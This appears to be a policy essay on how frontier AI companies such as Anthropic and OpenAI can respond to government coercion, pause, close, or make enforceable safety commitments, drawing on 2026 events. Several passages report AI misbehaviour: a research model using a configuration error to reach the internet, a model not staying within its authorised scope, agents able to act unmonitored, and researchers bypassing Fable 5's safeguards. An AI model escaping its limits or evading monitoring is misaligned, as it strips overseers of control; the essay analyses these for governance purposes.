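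The D.C. Circuit's majority applied a broader statute. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating the product. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

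Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply-chain risk, which is that a supplier might secretly tamper with a product. The majority's reading could cover nearly every AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If that reading stands, the government will have a legal reason to exclude any company that builds its principles into a model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government could use the 2018 act against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

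The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, but the one under Section 3252 does not. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies or ordinary businesses from using it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, ruled out Anthropic's return in October (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

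Anthropic could withstand this dispute better than most suppliers, because government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint. It still told investors in its prospectus that the events could cause material losses, since customers and partners may also avoid a company that the government dislikes.

### Eighteen days in June

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 had a different legal basis. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

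At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models. According to Harvard Law Review, the government sent the letter privately, but Bloomberg published it four days later. Its main requirement was that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, 2026).

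Lutnick's order to cut off foreigners included those inside the United States, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

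The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said it had seen only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it reported that in its own tests, which others could check, every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

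The order's legal basis looked weak. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also restricted every foreigner under a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, so access gives away some of the technology.

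Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, before any court had settled the matter. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic negotiated during those weeks and made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this built on nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic may have wanted to do it anyway. Still, the government got lasting promises by using an order that might not have survived in court.

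### A voluntary accord and a threat

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

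Emil Michael, a member of that force, vowed later in October to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company can legally leave a voluntary accord, but after June its directors would have to consider whether its next model might go offline if the company left.

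A week after Michael's interview, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic had warned investors its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Amodei had dinner with Trump around the time of the accord, however, so relations are not entirely hostile.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Is it legal? | How fast is it? | Likely effect |
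|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Yes for a contract, but possibly a crime for a valid compulsory order | Immediate | The government turns to another supplier |
| Sue | Yes | Weeks for a first ruling, months for a final one | Can remove an unlawful penalty, but cannot make the government a customer |
| Publish the demand | Yes, unless it is classified or under a secrecy order | Hours | Brings outside support and possibly retaliation |
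| Move abroad | Yes in principle, but the company may need an export licence | Years | Puts the company under another government |
| Shut down | Usually, if no order forbids it | Days | Ends the company's part in the work and leaves its equipment behind |
| Destroy the models | Usually before an order, but possibly a serious crime after one | Hours, if the company holds every copy | Delays the government while someone trains a replacement |

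Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses the company objected to, but didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude. Google had signed its own Pentagon contract that spring. If every leading company had refused the same uses, the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternatives. But an agreement among competitors not to sell to a customer could break competition law, so each company would have to decide separately and announce its limits in advance.

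Lawsuits were fast enough to be useful in the spring but not in June. Lin's first ruling came 23 days after Hegseth's determination, whereas the export controls lasted only 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to rule, and by then the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed. A company could save some days by drafting its legal papers in advance and having an expert ready to testify about the harm. It could also build a reliable nationality check, so that it could comply with an order restricting foreigners' access to a model without cutting off Americans too.

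Publishing the demand brought Anthropic support. It posted its statement the day it received the letter, and two days later more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). How much this support helped is unclear, because Anthropic was also fixing the problem. Publicity can also provoke officials. Judge Lin found that they had punished Anthropic partly for speaking out, although their own public attacks became evidence against them in her court.

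If a demand is secret, publishing it may be a crime. A company could make sure in advance that at least one independent director has a security clearance, so that someone outside management can see a classified order and ask lawyers with clearances to challenge it. It could also take a classified complaint to the congressional intelligence committees.

One weakness of shutting down as a defence against a government is that the data centres and model weights would still exist. Officials could try to buy or seize them, and no working company would be left to resist. The government could not force the researchers to stay, but it could offer them jobs.

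### Why moving abroad is difficult

An AI company that moved abroad would have to take its models with it, and an export order can forbid that. The June letter covered sending or taking either model out of the United States "in any manner", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. It also covered moving a model from one foreign country to another. So if Anthropic had tried to move to London that week, it would have needed a licence to send the weights there, and another to move them on to Paris. The rule about foreign persons would also have stopped many of its engineers from working on the models until the move was over.

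Moving abroad before any order exists is easier, because the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of advanced model weights. But a company cannot move several thousand employees in secret, and it would have to leave its data centres behind. Replacing them would take huge numbers of AI chips, many of which need American licences for export to some countries. The government could notice the preparations and send an "is informed" letter long before the company was ready.

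The government can also secure a veto in advance. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government demanded, as a condition of the deal, a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters or moving production and jobs abroad. An AI company that needed federal approval for a merger, or a federal loan for a power plant, might face similar terms.

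A company could keep a second laboratory abroad from the beginning, with its own staff, computers and copies of the weights. Work could then continue there if the government took control of the American office. But the second country's government could also intervene. Britain, for example, can block or unwind some purchases of AI companies on national security grounds. Keeping weights in two countries also means that either government might seize a copy.

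### Destroying the models before or after an order

Until someone demands a model, the company that owns it can generally delete it, as companies do with old software. The company still has to respect its contracts, and its directors should record an honest reason for thinking that deletion serves the company. At a public benefit corporation, that reason could include preventing harm to the public.

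Deleting a model after the government has validly ordered it would be a wilful refusal to supply it, and could be a crime. If the model counted as national-defence material, prosecutors might also use the federal sabotage law, under which destroying such material to obstruct national defence carries up to 20 years in prison. A company that is already in court must also preserve evidence. Employees would probably hesitate to delete the model, and the plan should not depend on their willingness to risk prison.

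Deleting model weights before a government order arrives may also be illegal. A federal law against destroying records to obstruct an official matter covers destruction "in contemplation of" that matter, so it may apply to executives who hear on Monday that an order is coming and delete the weights on Tuesday. It would be safer for the company to delete certain models on a fixed schedule, for example 90 days after a dangerous research experiment ends, whatever the government is doing at the time. The company would need to adopt the schedule for ordinary safety reasons, long before any dispute, and suspend it whenever the law required it to keep evidence.

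Such a schedule would suit experimental models better than commercial ones. Customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own services, so Anthropic would have to find and delete every copy, including any on classified military networks. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Even complete deletion would only cause a delay, because people who know how to train a model can train another if they have the data and computers.

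### Control that arrives gradually

Under "soft nationalization", a government gains control of a private company step by step, through contracts, conditions, loans and informal requests rather than a single order, while the shareholders still own the company. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, imagines how this might happen to Anthropic.

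In jhallard's story, the government first demands an existing model without its usage limits. That model soon falls behind, so officials ask for the newest one and find that it has learned to refuse some military tasks. They compel the company to retrain it. A few senior researchers leave, investors worry, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Finally, the government guarantees the company's debts in exchange for seats on the board. By then, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

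jhallard's story is a thought experiment with invented details, and events have supported it only in part. In June the government gained a say over who could use Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. But Anthropic did not collapse, and by October it had filed to list its shares. That doesn't refute jhallard, because nobody had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude for military use, which is what drives the researchers away in the story. The government also acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, mostly by turning grants into shares, without a crisis of this kind.

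jhallard thinks the government could also simply wait. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, because they can leave. As AI takes over more of the research, the company may come to depend on a dozen or so executives, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. If so, a plan that relies on a staff walkout will become less credible every year, and the company should have its legal defences ready before then.

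If a government gains control gradually, it is hard to choose a trigger for the contingency plan because each step can look reasonable. It is sensible to let officials test a dangerous model before release, and to delay the release if they find a flaw. But after agreeing to ten such requests, the directors may find they can no longer refuse the eleventh. A company could base the trigger on the number of steps instead of waiting for one large enough to cause alarm.

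Suppose the imaginary company's plan requires an outside review if any two of these five events happen within two years: officials choose which customers may use a model; officials require a change in how the company trains one; a government acquires shares or a board seat; a secrecy rule prevents managers from telling the independent directors about an order; and officials disobey a court ruling in the company's favour. Three outsiders who own no shares in the company must then review whether it still controls its own mission, and report to the board within 60 days.

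Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed a review by July 2026. Officials chose which customers could use Mythos 5, and the new filter that Anthropic built to satisfy them was at least close to a required change in training. The outsiders might well have decided that Anthropic was still in control, and the false alarm would then have taken up a few weeks of their time. That risk is acceptable when the rule only triggers a review, but it would be absurd to trigger a shutdown on the same evidence.

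The outsiders cannot count an event that is kept secret from them. To address this, the company could have managers certify to them every month that no secret order exists, and treat a missing certificate as one of the five events. Some internet companies have published similar statements, known as warrant canaries, but American courts have not clearly decided whether a government can force a company to keep issuing one that is no longer true.

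## Could a company pause, shut down or settle for weaker products?

A company can also stop without waiting for an official order. Shovelain's checklist suggests shutting down or moving to sub-AGI products if dangerous AGI is feasible before AI safety is. A pause is a milder option. The three responses differ most in how easily the company could reverse them. After a pause of a few weeks, the company still has its staff, computers and customers. A company that settles for weaker products keeps a business, but its best researchers would probably leave and its models would fall behind, so returning to the frontier would take years and a lot of new money. A company that closes cannot come back, although its former employees can build the same thing elsewhere.

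A pause is the natural response to uncertain evidence, because a false alarm delays work by only a few weeks. But if a pause is easy to reverse, the company can also easily end it too soon.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise to pause was in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2 (2025), one threshold for stronger safeguards was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards immediately, it would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was that somebody might steal them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

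This was close to a complete contingency plan, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. Anthropic also promised to prepare procedures for a pause and to run exercises, much as Järviniemi had asked. But it wrote in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

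Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), the company's commitments to delay a model depend on what its competitors are doing. The table compares the two versions for a "highly capable" model with inadequate safeguards.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
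| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | Pause, or lower the required safeguards and acknowledge the risk | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

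The third row is the race that worries people most, and it is also the likeliest, because the leading companies are so close together.

The new version also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Suppose it builds such a model and thinks there is an even chance that a competitor's secret project is three months behind. It has no clear evidence that it is alone, so the first commitment does not apply. It knows little about the competitor's safeguards, so the second does not apply either. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to pause unless it used the footnote, but the new version lets it choose whether to continue.

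The commitments also cover fewer models. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The biological weapons threshold in version 2.2 was far lower. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against such weapons, but it no longer promises to stop training if those protections prove inadequate.

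### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If it stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument has some force, because in the earlier racing example the company with one careless rival did better by staying in the race. But the old footnote already covered careless rivals, and it required Anthropic to take a visible step to use the exception.

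GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a real defect, and the contributor to evhub's thread who expected risk estimates to drift below the threshold had predicted it. But the new policy creates a similar incentive, because Anthropic can now avoid a delay by concluding that a competitor is close behind. Outsiders would find that conclusion harder to check than a test result.

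Holden Karnofsky, who had advised AI companies to keep most of their commitments non-binding, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. One commenter replied that the old text was clearly unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change.

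Karnofsky is right that the old promise was never very binding. In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust but without needing its consent. But the critic is right that something was lost, because an employee or journalist could have shown any breach of the old promise by comparing it with Anthropic's conduct. The new promise is more honest about what Anthropic would probably do under pressure, but it would be very hard to catch Anthropic breaking it.

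Later revisions have not restored the old pledge. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic might pause in situations its commitments do not cover. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, a useful improvement because the reviewers can publish their disagreements. Version 3.4, in July, guaranteed access to the unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, rather than for all staff with ordinary clearance. Its list of governance commitments no longer includes exercises for a pause. More may change soon, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a separate policy on how fast AI development should go.

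### The pauses of 2026

Less than six months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, OpenAI paused some of its training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, on the latest models it meant to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also moved resources to safety. In September OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, over security concerns (the Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's largest pause came in November, when it paused the release of advanced models to improve safety (Scripps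 News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

| Company and month | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
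| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Indefinitely, when Reuters reported it |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model, and the general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

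Anthropic had also reported a smaller pause on 31 August, saying it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Neither company waited for its competitors to stop, so a frontier developer can pause alone for a few weeks. This is weak evidence about longer pauses, because a company loses little of its lead in eleven days, and customers keep paying for existing models while it trains nothing new. The pauses still set the companies back. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research, and its new monitoring increases the computing power used by the monitored work by an estimated 20%. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly.

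OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after its models had escaped their limits. Anthropic's November delay is more encouraging in this respect because it was a precaution. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But it has not published what would satisfy it.

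OpenAI's monitoring rules include a small contingency plan that is better than most larger ones. Automated systems watch what its models do with tools, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a response and who decides, and the work stops when people are unsure. Under Anthropic's commitments about competitors, by contrast, the company can continue when it is unsure. OpenAI's rule covers only individual pieces of work, though, so nobody applying it has to justify halting the whole business.

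Restarting was less well organised. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

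*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause, and that a project make a positive case for safety before each new stage. A company could also make such a case before restarting. Before it pauses, or within the first few days, it could write down what evidence would justify resuming and let its embedded evaluators judge whether it has met that standard. For OpenAI in September, the standard might have been that outside testers had spent a week trying to reach the internet from a secured environment and failed. OpenAI could probably have met it with only a short extra delay.

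### The case for closing a frontier company

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". Stopping would nearly amount to closing the company, but the promise has no measurable trigger and doesn't say who would decide. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If Zvi is right, the company would stop only after its leaders had given up that belief.

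Some people who worry about human extinction think a frontier developer should close now. It would announce that its technology could kill everyone, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that it refuses to be the one responsible. They hope governments would take the danger seriously if they saw a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars give up its business. Competitors who say they would slow down if others did would also have an example to follow. They do not expect the closure to end the race by itself. They ask anyone who favours closing later to say under what conditions the company should close, and how outsiders could know that it would do it.

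The most common objection is that competitors would take the company's staff and customers. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 and the Pentagon's quick move away from Claude in 2026 both support it. The objection is strongest for the most careful company, since its departure would leave the field to less careful ones.

A company that closed could also no longer set an example in hiring, advise governments as a leading developer or study its own new models. Supporters of closure reply that the company could first spend all its money on safety research and on persuading others to coordinate. Much of that research does not need a new frontier model, and other companies might give its researchers access to theirs. This is a good reply about research but a weaker one about influence, because officials may stop listening to a company that is running out of money.

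The public might also misread the announcement. If a small company in Europe closed and cited the risk of extinction, people might conclude that it could not compete. If a loss-making American company did so, they might take it as a sign that a bubble was ending. People would probably believe only OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and perhaps not even them during a fall in the stock market. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading but had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News. A company would be more credible if it closed after a profitable quarter, published its evidence, and had outside evaluators confirm what they could.

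In the earlier racing example, how strong this signal must be depends on the remaining competitors. With several similarly careful competitors, the chance of a safe outcome was 57.5% if company A stayed and 57% if it left. Closing would therefore be worthwhile if it frightened governments or competitors into raising that chance by more than half a percentage point. With a single careless competitor, the figures were 40% and 30%, so the signal would have to add more than ten points. Supporters and opponents of closure may disagree more about how careless the remaining companies are than about whether a signal would help.

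Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research gives closure a narrower role. His *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for Magma, an imaginary responsible developer that aims for one of three outcomes: building AI systems trustworthy enough to take over from its human researchers, helping to bring about a long coordinated pause, or deliberately destroying itself as a frontier company. Clymer has Magma scale up aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up its own research and development. Magma would therefore give up its position only after using it to prepare, whereas supporters of immediate closure want companies to give theirs up now.

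The weakness of waiting is that Magma would have to destroy itself when its shares were worth the most and its leaders were most confident of winning. Amodei said in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development, so that time may be near for real companies. A company that adopted Clymer's plan would need to choose its trigger soon. It could promise, for example, to end frontier development if its models were doing most of its research and two independent evaluators could not confirm that the models followed instructions when nobody was watching.

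### What closing would cost Anthropic

One can estimate from Anthropic's accounts whether a frontier company could afford to close. The Tech Portal gives these figures, based on the company's prospectus and reports of its share sale.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | 131.8 |
| Money raised in November | 107.3 |
| **Total available** | **239.1** |
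| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure | 895.4 |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | 69.8 |

This leaves out what Anthropic has earned and spent since September, and the fees for the share sale. The money would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, but only about 27% of the total. Anthropic expects to pay the rest from future revenue, which would end if it closed.

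Anthropic would not necessarily owe the whole $895.4 billion. Under American contract law, a supplier who loses a customer can usually claim only what it has actually lost, and is expected to make reasonable efforts to find another customer. If the suppliers could resell everything for 80% of the agreed price, Anthropic would owe them the other 20%, about $179 billion, and would have $60 billion left for its staff and other debts. At 70%, it would owe about $269 billion and be insolvent. The break-even point is about 73%. Contracts that require payment whether or not the customer uses the service could increase the bill.

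Anthropic would have trouble closing on principle because the companies most likely to pay nearly full price for its computing power are its competitors. It could pay its debts only if they took over most of its computers and used them to speed up their own work. If the closure instead persuaded governments to restrain AI, demand for computing power would fall and Anthropic might go bankrupt.

Anthropic would also lose control over what happens to its models if it went bankrupt. Unpaid suppliers can ask a court to put a company into bankruptcy. The company could then cancel its contracts, and the suppliers would share whatever money was left. Federal law limits what landlords can claim for the rest of a long lease, which might reduce the bill for some data centres. But whoever runs a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and Claude's weights would be among Anthropic's most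 valuable assets. The court could approve a sale to the highest bidder, who might be the least careful company in the industry. If Anthropic had deleted the weights just beforehand, creditors could accuse the directors of destroying property that should have been used to pay them. A company that wants to control what happens to its models should therefore close while it can still pay everyone.

In Delaware, dissolving a company normally requires a board resolution and a majority of the votes, so Anthropic's founders could probably win the vote with their 50.1% if the board agreed. The other shareholders would then divide what remained after the company paid its debts. In the 80% example, that is at most $60 billion for shares worth about $1.3 trillion, or less than five cents on the dollar. They would certainly sue. Directors of a public benefit corporation could answer that they had weighed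 the public's safety against the shareholders' money, and the founders could add that they had lost more than almost anyone.

The investors who bought in November might have a better claim if they argued that Anthropic had been planning for its own closure and did not tell them. Securities law makes a company liable for important omissions from its prospectus, so a closure plan is safest if the company discloses it before selling shares. Disclosure would lower the share price somewhat, but later shareholders would have much less to complain about. Some of the investors who would lose the most from a closure are also suppliers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft bought $26 billion of shares in November, and Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

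### Companies that left the frontier

Selling weaker products would avoid many of these losses. Several companies survived for a while after they gave up building the most capable models, so their experience is a guide to what else an AI company can sell.

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, trained its own language models and was once Germany's main hope of competing with OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding. The next year its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to make a business. The company turned to software that helps businesses and public bodies use AI, including other companies' models.

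Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with part of the research team under a licensing deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that resembled Microsoft's with Inflection. Dominic Perella, who became interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive for a start-up. Character.AI kept the app, used models that others had released openly, and sold subscriptions and advertising. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI made a similar choice in early 2025 and began selling business software based on DeepSeek's models.

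These companies left because they could not afford to stay, not mainly for safety, and that made the decision easier. Investors may be relieved when a company that is falling behind stops spending, but they would lose a fortune if a leading company did the same. So these cases show that a company can survive without frontier models, but they are very weak evidence of whether a leading company would choose to give them up.

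Weaker models can also be unsafe. Parents sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to suicides and self-harm among teenagers, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. A company that moves to sub-AGI products may avoid building something that escapes human control, but it still needs people to test those products.

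Weaker products would also bring in far less money. In 2025 Character.AI expected its revenue to reach about $50 million a year, which would cover roughly six hours of the commitments Anthropic has to meet over the next 12 months. A frontier company could not replace its income with a companion app or consulting work.

A company would do much better to keep selling the models it already has. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which is almost as much as the $69.8 billion due within 12 months. But it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A company that stopped developing new models would save on research and training, but its customers would gradually leave for better models.

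Suppose Anthropic earned $68 billion in the first year after stopping, and its revenue then halved every year. Its future revenue would total about $136 billion. Together with the $239 billion it already has, that would cover about 42% of its commitments, before it paid any employees. Even if its customers never left, it would need nearly ten years of revenue to cover the commitments left after spending the $239 billion. It could also resell the computing power it no longer used for training, but the likely buyers would again be its competitors.

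The company would also have to define "weaker". No one could build today's frontier models two years ago, and OpenAI's leaders already talk about AGI as having arrived. If a company waits until everyone agrees that AGI is feasible, the products it already sells may be too capable to count as sub-AGI. A fixed ceiling would be clearer. The company could promise to sell nothing that scores above a named model on tests that outsiders run, and to keep that ceiling even when competitors pass it.

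Anthropic could have made both a pivot and a closure cheaper when it ordered its computers. A right to cancel for 15% of the remaining price, for example, would have capped the cost of leaving at about $134 billion, which it could pay today. Suppliers would have charged more for such a right, and some would have refused because they borrow against these contracts to build data centres. But Anthropic will keep signing new contracts as long as it grows, and each one without a right to cancel makes it more expensive to keep Amodei's promise to stop.

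## What makes a commitment hard to break?

Keeping Amodei's promise to stop would require a great sacrifice from Anthropic, but the company could break it with few consequences because nobody outside could enforce it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why people sometimes want their commitments to be hard to break. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. Schelling saw a similar benefit in a company's legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend it money. A company that wants its staff, its rivals or the public to rely on a promise also needs somebody who can punish it for breaking the promise.

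### A simple test

Decision-makers keep a promise when the chance of enforcement, multiplied by what they would lose, is greater than what they would gain by breaking it. The figures below are illustrative and can be in any unit of money.

| Situation | Chance of enforcement | Loss if enforced | Expected loss | Gain from breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 5 | Break |
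| Two independent enforcers | 0.36 | 20 | 7.2 | 5 | Keep |
| Two enforcers who rely on the same information | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 5 | Break |
| Two independent enforcers, but the company has doubled in value | 0.36 | 20 | 7.2 | 10 | Break |

In the second row, each enforcer has a 0.8 chance of failing to act, so there is a 0.64 chance that both fail and a 0.36 chance that at least one acts. In the third row, the second enforcer adds nothing because both would miss the same breach. The last row describes the usual situation of a successful AI company. A penalty that looked severe when the founders agreed to it can be trivial by the time they want to break the promise.

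The loss also has to fall on the people who decide. If a chief executive would make $500 million from a forbidden sale, and the buyer would pay any fine out of the company's money afterwards, the fine does not deter the chief executive.

The test leaves out conscience, which leads people to keep many promises that nobody could enforce. But a contingency plan is partly for cases where conscience isn't enough. The test also doesn't show whether a promise is wise. A rule that is hard to break is also hard to correct, which is why Karnofsky preferred non-binding commitments for events that nobody can describe in advance.

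Schelling suggested two other methods that AI companies could use. One is to hand the decision to an agent with different incentives, as Anthropic did in part with its trust. The other is to divide a large promise into small instalments, so that a company gains little by breaking one and puts the rest at risk. For example, a quarterly share of computing power for safety research is easier to believe than a single promise to share AGI when it arrives.

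### Who can undo each instrument

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The chief executive | Embarrassment is the only penalty |
| Company policy | Managers and the board | They can revise it just before it would apply |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | The company can also break it and pay damages |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of the voting shares, or more if the certificate says so | Founders may hold the majority |
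| Special share | Its holder must agree | The holder can give way, as the Reuters trustees did |
| Outside trust | The trustees, or whoever has the power to override them | Trustees may lack information or nerve |
| Statute | The legislature | The penalty may be small |

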